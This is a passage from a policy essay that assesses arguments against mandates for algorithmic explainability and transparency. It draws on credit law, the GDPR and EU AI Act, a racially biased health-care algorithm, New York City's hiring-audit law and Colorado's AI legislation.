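On this evidence, New was right that making a lender use a fully transparent model can be a bad trade-off, because it made predictions worse and did little to reduce the disparity. But the best result came from a complex model whose lender had to satisfy a regulator with an explanation, so requiring explanations did not mean requiring less effective AI. The 0.9 points that remained under the standard explanation suggest roughly how much a generic tool can miss. These explanations were for a regulator, though, and a rejected applicant would still need a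 reason that applied to her.

After New had left, the Center for Data Innovation (2023) cited this research in a June 2023 filing to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency. The filing said the research showed that "one cannot maximize explainability without a loss of system accuracy". Hodan Omaar, the senior policy analyst who signed it, also reported the paper's advice that audits should target particular kinds of error, and concluded that audits need not make every decision explainable. The filing described part of the paper fairly, but it did not mention that explained complex models had beaten simple ones on both accuracy and fairness, a result that makes the trade-off much less severe than its opening line suggests.

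Omaar also cited a 2019 experiment in which 327 people used systems for detecting offensive tweets. People generally trusted more accurate systems more, but adding explanations to a highly accurate system reduced their trust in it. This might matter to a company choosing a product. But a person who was denied a loan wants a reason so that she can challenge the decision, and if the system got her case wrong, a good explanation should perhaps lower her trust in it.

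### Does existing law already cover it?

New also argued that explainability mandates would be redundant where the law already requires reasons for a decision. He and Castro gave the examples of a bank refusing a loan and a company firing an employee.

The loan example is sound. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) describes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, known as Regulation B. A lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons, and these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must include every principal reason but need not say how much each factor counted. According to the rules, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. One acceptable method is to list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also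 lets people see their credit reports and dispute mistakes.

The employment example is much weaker. In most of the United States, a private employer can dismiss a worker without giving a reason, although a few states, such as Minnesota, require one if the worker asks. Job applicants generally have no right to be told why an employer rejected them. A 2019 Illinois law partly fills this gap by requiring employers to explain beforehand how AI will assess a video interview. New opposed this kind of algorithm-specific rule.

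Pasquale (2025) writes in *Data Access and AI Explainability* that even the Fair Credit Reporting Act does not require disclosure of the data behind many kinds of algorithmic lending. He imagines a lender that scores people on the websites they visit, the food they buy and the music they play. An applicant who could see only her ordinary credit report could not find mistakes in that data.

Credit law also poses a problem for New, because it may require more than the new rules he objected to. In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces Regulation B, issued a circular telling lenders that they could not excuse a failure to give reasons by saying their technology was too complicated to understand. The bureau also warned that explanations based on "approximate models" might not be accurate enough. O'Shaughnessy recounts that it had been more accommodating under the first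 Trump administration, when it stressed the rules' "built-in flexibility". The circular is a policy statement that new leadership can withdraw, but Regulation B itself requires the reasons to be accurate.

On the circular's strict reading, a lender might have to give up a black box that it could explain only approximately. That is very close to the ban New feared, and it would come from a law he presented as the sensible alternative. O'Shaughnessy reports that the rules were already making lenders cautious before 2022, and may have led some to prefer interpretable models for important decisions. But the rules also created a market for tools that help lenders comply, and many analysts think post hoc explanations can satisfy them. Lenders have had a duty to give reasons for decades, and they still use automated scoring.

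### The European right to an explanation

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information" about "the logic involved" when a company makes a decision about them by purely automated means and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A recital, which helps courts interpret the law but is not binding, mentions a right to an explanation of the particular decision. Neither requires the algorithm to be simple.

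In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice settled much of what Article 15 requires in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the company thought the information contained trade secrets, it had to give the information to the regulator or court, which would weigh the two sides' interests.

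The judges also suggested that a company could comply by telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company can do this with a black box. The bank in the car-loan example could rerun its model with the applicant's debts reduced by $2,000, then by $4,000, and so on until the answer changed. The resulting explanation would be true of the model because it came from the model's own output, so it would avoid Rudin's objection to explanations from a second, approximate model. It would still be incomplete, because paying off debts might be only one of many changes that would have worked, and the applicant would not learn how the model treats other people.

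So European law does not seem to require the kind of explanation New feared, one that only a less accurate system could provide. It does add work for companies, which cannot yet be sure how much detail will satisfy a court. It also applies to every sector, and New opposed such broad rules regardless of their technical effects.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a further right to ask an organisation that used a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This covers cases where a human made the final choice with the system's help, which the GDPR right may miss. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it avoids some of the duplication New complained about. Like the 2025 ruling, it requires an explanation of the decision without restricting what kind of model the organisation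 may use. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026, but because the Act's high-risk rules have been delayed, people may not be able to rely on it before 2 December 2027.

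## Human decisions, market incentives and New's alternative

New also argues that transparency and explainability mandates hold algorithms to a standard that nobody applies to people. New and Castro cite research showing that taxi drivers often pass by passengers because of their race, and that employers may reject qualified applicants with African-American-sounding names. Yet no law requires drivers to report why they didn't stop, or employers to write notes on every CV. They argue that if a decision is important enough to need an explanation, it should need one whether or not an algorithm was involved. A company can also avoid a rule that covers only algorithms by handing the decision back to people, who may be more biased.

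Kate Crawford, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the social effects of AI, held a similar principle, wanting "equivalent due-process protections for algorithmic decisions as for human decisions". But she was thinking of government, where people often have a right to a reason or a hearing, so for her equal treatment meant more disclosure about algorithms. New was thinking mainly of private companies, so for him it meant less, and the principle alone doesn't show which of them was right.

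New and Castro concede the main reason to treat algorithms differently, which is scale. A loan officer who makes mistakes handles only a few applications a week, while a flawed algorithm could misjudge hundreds. They write that "increased risk warrants greater regulatory scrutiny", but add that a bad human process can also do great damage, as when banks lent to people without proof of income before the 2008 financial crisis. Scale is therefore a reason to look harder at any procedure that a company applies to thousands of people, including a rulebook for its staff.

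Their comparison leaves out what happens when many institutions use the same product. A woman wrongly refused a car loan by one bank may get it from another if each bank relies on its own staff, but if they all buy the same scoring software, the other banks will probably make the same mistake.

People may also defer to a machine. New and Castro themselves describe how a sentencing program trained on harsh sentences for black defendants could seem to confirm a judge's unconscious bias and worsen the disparity. In that case, leaving the final decision to a person would offer little protection.

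Algorithms are easier to test than people, however. Researchers have to send out large numbers of fictitious applications to find out whether employers discriminate by name, but a company could run the same CV through its hiring software under different names in an afternoon. It is therefore reasonable to expect more testing of algorithms than of people.

New's comparison of algorithms with people is most useful where data exist on the errors of both. Stapp, who reviewed the 2018 report favourably, pointed out that human drivers caused more than 37,000 deaths in the United States in 2016. He asked whether self-driving cars should have to wait until they never kill anyone, or only until they are safer than human drivers.

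### Do companies have reason to fix biased systems?

New and Castro expected market pressure to deal with most biased algorithms, because errors cost money. A bank, for example, loses money when it lends to someone who can't repay or turns away someone who would have repaid. They predicted that if a company found racial bias in its hiring software and told others, nobody else would buy the product.

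Market incentives work best for errors that a company can see. A bank soon learns about its bad loans, but it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. A company that finds bias in its hiring software also has a reason not to tell anyone, since rejected applicants might sue.

Even a lender that knows about an error may not want to pay to correct it. Here is an invented example. Each year 1,500 creditworthy people with short credit histories apply to a lender for car loans. Its model wrongly refuses 20% of them, but only 5% of other creditworthy applicants. Correcting the model is profitable only if

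$$n \cdot d \cdot v > c,$$

where $n$ is the number of creditworthy applicants in the group, $d$ is the reduction in the share wrongly refused, $v$ is the profit on each loan, and $c$ is the yearly cost of the correction. Reducing the error rate to 5% would produce $1{,}500 \times 0.15 = 225$ more loans. At a profit of $400 each, these are worth $90,000 a year. If the extra data and checks cost $150,000, the lender will leave the model alone.

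If each of those 225 people lost $1,000 in wages for lack of a car, the correction would be worth $315,000 to the lender and the applicants together, more than twice its cost, but the lender would receive only $90,000 of that. If the group were ten times as large and the cost stayed the same, the lender would gain $900,000 in profit and have good reason to make the correction, so the incentive New relied on is weakest for small groups.

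The law can change this calculation. *An Examination of the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (MacCarthy, 2019) gives the example of Amazon, which found that an experimental hiring algorithm disproportionately rejected women. Amazon dropped the project after it could fix only some of the causes. MacCarthy credits this to Amazon's awareness of the legal risk. The example supports New's view that existing discrimination law can discipline the users of algorithms, but it is weaker evidence that the market alone would have done so.

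### The health-care algorithm

A commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help is a serious problem for New's argument about incentives. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared Black and White patients with the same risk score from the algorithm. The Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness, so the score did not measure need equally well for both groups. Removing the disparity would have raised the proportion of extra-help patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

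The algorithm gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients because its developer had chosen to predict the cost of care and treat it as a measure of need. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them.

New and Castro assumed that a biased algorithm is an inaccurate one, so its owner will notice and suffer from the errors. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study of the same problem, notes that this algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. A hospital that checked the predictions against its bills would have found nothing wrong.

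Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that, after the researchers showed the manufacturer their results, it confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with them on a version that predicted a combination of costs and chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, but the manufacturer's check makes it unlikely that the bias was limited to that centre.

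New could find some support for his argument here. The company cooperated, apparently without an order from a regulator, and the researchers found the bias by comparing scores with patients' health, which does not require source code. A hospital would have learned more from a plain statement that the score predicted cost than from the code. But outsiders had to find the problem, and by then the product already affected millions of people.

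### How algorithmic accountability would work

New's proposal for algorithmic accountability relies on two kinds of control. New and Castro let the operator choose which controls to use, because a method that suits a bank may not suit a hospital.

Some controls check that the system acts as the operator intends. These include transparency, explainability, confidence measures and procedural regularity. With a confidence measure, a bank whose software is only 80% sure that a payment is fraudulent could send the payment to an employee instead of blocking it automatically. Procedural regularity means applying the same process in every case, so that the operator can judge a system by its results even if nobody can explain its individual decisions. Cryptographic methods can prove that an operator followed the same process each time without revealing the process.

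Other controls, such as impact assessments, error analysis and bias testing, are meant to detect harm, including harm the operator did not intend. New and Castro suggest that the Department of Veterans Affairs could assess a program for diagnosing mental illness before adopting it, then again after a year of use.

A regulator would step in when an operator had broken an existing law and caused significant harm. It would ask whether the operator could show it had effective controls to make sure the algorithm worked as intended. The regulator would increase the penalty if the controls were missing or superficial. If they were thorough, it could probably conclude that the operator had been neither negligent nor malicious. It would then ask whether the operator had been able to identify and correct harmful outcomes, and would increase the penalty if not.

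If an operator passed on both questions but still caused harm, the regulator would weigh that harm against the algorithm's benefits, much as the FTC does when deciding whether a business practice is unfair. Operators that caused serious harm deliberately or through negligence would face the heaviest penalties, while a harmless accident would bring little or no penalty. For harm caused without breaking the law, as in some fatal accidents involving self-driving cars, New and Castro suggest something like an air-crash investigation, which can end in public safety recommendations even if nobody is at fault.

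This is a sensible way to decide how much to punish an operator once a regulator knows about the harm, but it is less useful for discovering harm. A hospital that used the cost-based algorithm could have shown that the algorithm predicted costs as designed. The hospital would have failed on the second question if it had never compared patients' health by race, but a patient who missed out on extra help had no way of knowing she should complain. New and Castro also say that policymakers should not require every algorithm to meet their standard, so an operator could go without controls and hope nobody noticed. Stapp, who saw part of this gap, praised the penalty scheme but thought regulators and industry should also consider how to build in good practice before anyone is harmed. He suggested that mandatory error analysis or confidence measures might be necessary for important decisions made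 by complex algorithms.

Nicol Turner-Lee of the Brookings Institution raised a different objection at the Center's panel the day after the report came out. According to New's *Event Recap*, she agreed that operators should be accountable but argued that developers should also bear some responsibility for keeping their systems free of bias. The report argues instead that a biased algorithm harms nobody until someone uses it, and that operators who face penalties will demand better products. That may work for a large bank that can test what it buys. In the health-care case, though, the developer made the mistake, sold the flawed algorithm to many health systems, and was much better placed than any one of them to find and fix the problem.

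### Government algorithms and AI Now

New accepted stricter rules for government, where he thought market pressure was weak. New and Castro point out that a biased parole algorithm hurts the prisoners it keeps in jail but does the courts little harm. They also discuss Indiana, where wrongful refusals of welfare benefits rose dramatically after the state automated its decisions.

They thought it was probably appropriate to require open-source code for algorithms that influence judges, an idea they took from Caleb Watney of the R Street Institute, another think tank. They also thought agencies should have to do impact assessments before using algorithms for decisions with high social or economic stakes, such as who receives benefits, and might have to publish the assessments.

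The AI Now Institute went further, urging public agencies to stop using black boxes that outsiders could not scrutinise. Crawford argued that people should be able to find out how such systems work and how they have been tested, and that agencies could often explain this without disclosing code. New and Castro approvingly cite AI Now's proposal for impact assessments, including its provision for outside audits. The remaining disagreement is over secret systems that seem to work well. AI Now would stop agencies from using them, while New and Castro would allow them outside the courts if the agency had assessed them thoroughly.

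AI Now has the stronger argument when a government decision can deprive someone of liberty or income, because that person can hardly go elsewhere. But New and Castro's exception for courts is an odd choice, since they admit that open-source code may reveal little about an advanced system.

Apart from the exchange with Turner-Lee, New replied to critics of this kind only in his reports. He and Castro praised a set of principles from researchers in fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, but thought the principles were written for developers and gave regulators too little guidance.

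New York City shows how hard it is to open even government systems to scrutiny. In August 2017, council member James Vacca introduced a bill that would have made city agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or police the city. Two weeks later, ProPublica and the New York Times revealed that the city's medical examiner had used a faulty algorithm to analyse DNA in thousands of criminal cases. Richardson (2019), in *Confronting Black Boxes*, recounts that the council still dropped the source code requirement in December and set up a task force instead. The city now publishes a yearly list of its algorithmic tools, but Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the list relies on agencies to declare what they use.

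### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

New had spent a year opposing mandates to disclose source code and explain algorithms when Booker, Wyden and Clarke introduced their bill in 2019. As MacCarthy notes, the bill included neither mandate. It would have required companies to assess high-risk systems for problems such as inaccuracy, bias and poor security, consult outside experts if reasonably possible, and "reasonably address" what they found.

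New still objected to it. He complained that it ignored human decisions, and argued that companies update software too often to write a new assessment for every minor change. He saw no reason to exempt firms with less than $50 million in revenue and data on fewer than a million people, since small firms can do harm too. He also thought the definition of high risk was far too broad, because it could cover a clothing shop that recorded its customers' gender to decide how to divide its floor space.

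The objections about floor space and updates seem right. New's first objection is weaker than it looks, because the bill also covered systems that help people make decisions, so a bank could not have avoided its requirements by having an employee approve each score. His criticisms also conflict with each other. Covering small firms and all high-risk human decisions would have made the bill far broader, and he already considered it too broad.

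New instead proposed making the assessments voluntary and rewarding companies for doing them. The FTC would issue guidelines. If it later found that a system had harmed consumers, it would presume that a company with a proper assessment had meant no harm, and could give the company 30 or 60 days to fix the problem. It could take action against companies that had done no assessment, done a poor one, or missed the deadline.

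This would give companies a reason to look for bias where the market gives them none. But the most careless companies would probably be the least likely to volunteer, and the FTC would still have to discover the harm. New did not say what people already harmed would receive. It is also unclear how his call for published assessments fits with a voluntary scheme, since a company might decline to do an assessment that would reveal its faults.

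In a New York Times op-ed that May, *The Legislation That Targets the Racist Impacts of Tech*, the law professors Margot Kaminski and Andrew Selbst called the bill "a good start" but doubted that it was robust enough to hold technology companies accountable. They stressed that developers make many choices that leave room for discrimination, including what data to use and what question to ask. Five months later, the health-care study showed what could happen when developers chose the wrong question. A good assessment might have caught the mistake before any hospital used the algorithm, whereas New's regulator would have acted afterwards.

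The bill's sponsors later moved closer to New's position on publishing assessments. Oduro, Moss and Metcalf (2022) describe in *Obligations to assess* a later version that would have required companies to produce summaries of their assessments for a public FTC database. Like the earlier version, it went to a committee, and neither became law.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is a practical test of a narrower mandate. It bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

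The audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's "impact ratio" is $0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8$. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

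Researchers checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) named the underlying problem, which is that employers have so much freedom to decide whether the law covers their tools that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Many audits lacked so much data on applicants' race or sex that tools with acceptable reported ratios might actually have fallen below 0.8.

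Some of this is what New predicted. Columbia News Service quotes a lawyer who said that clients had given up AI tools because of the law and were worried that older methods would reach fewer diverse candidates. That is one lawyer's account and does not show how common the response was. The journalist Hilke Schellmann described an easier way to avoid the law, which was to claim that a person took part in the decision.

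Weak enforcement is at least as good an explanation for the missing audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller examined the city's work in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". Among 32 companies, the city had found one apparent violation and the state's auditors found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). This also weakens the case for New's alternative, because judging whether a company's controls were thorough or its intentions good is much harder than checking whether it has posted an audit.

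### Colorado's retreat

Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024. It required organisations that used AI for important decisions to take steps against discrimination, including risk management and impact assessments. It never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time" with the first.

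The Colorado General Assembly's replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 in areas such as lending, jobs, housing and education. It drops the impact assessments. If a system materially influences a refusal, the operator must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language within 30 days. The applicant can correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for review by a trained person who "does not default to the system output". The operator does not have to disclose trade secrets.

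New would like much of this. The attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation, if it can be corrected, before taking the company to court, which closely resembles New's 2019 proposal. The attorney general's office also said in October 2026 that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw (2026) reports this promise in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, and complains that it is not binding. EPIC, which New had argued against in 2018, asked for stronger rules.

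But the law also mandates explanations in many sectors, and it covers only decisions that involve an algorithm, so New would presumably object to its basic design. It follows Turner-Lee on liability too. When an algorithm leads to unlawful discrimination, courts must divide fault between developer and operator according to how much each contributed.

Whether a company can avoid regulation by involving a human in its decisions depends on how legislators write the definitions. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares Colorado's law with California rules that take effect on the same day. California's rules apply only when a system substantially replaces human judgment, so a company can avoid them by having a qualified person review each decision, with the power to change it. Colorado's law also covers systems that guide or assist a person, if they materially influence the outcome.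 To avoid it, a Colorado bank would have to stop using the system's output or give it only a trivial role.

Colorado may have trouble enforcing even this lighter law. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. From January 2028, the attorney general must report how many cases the office has brought against developers and operators, and how many companies failed to fix violations in time.
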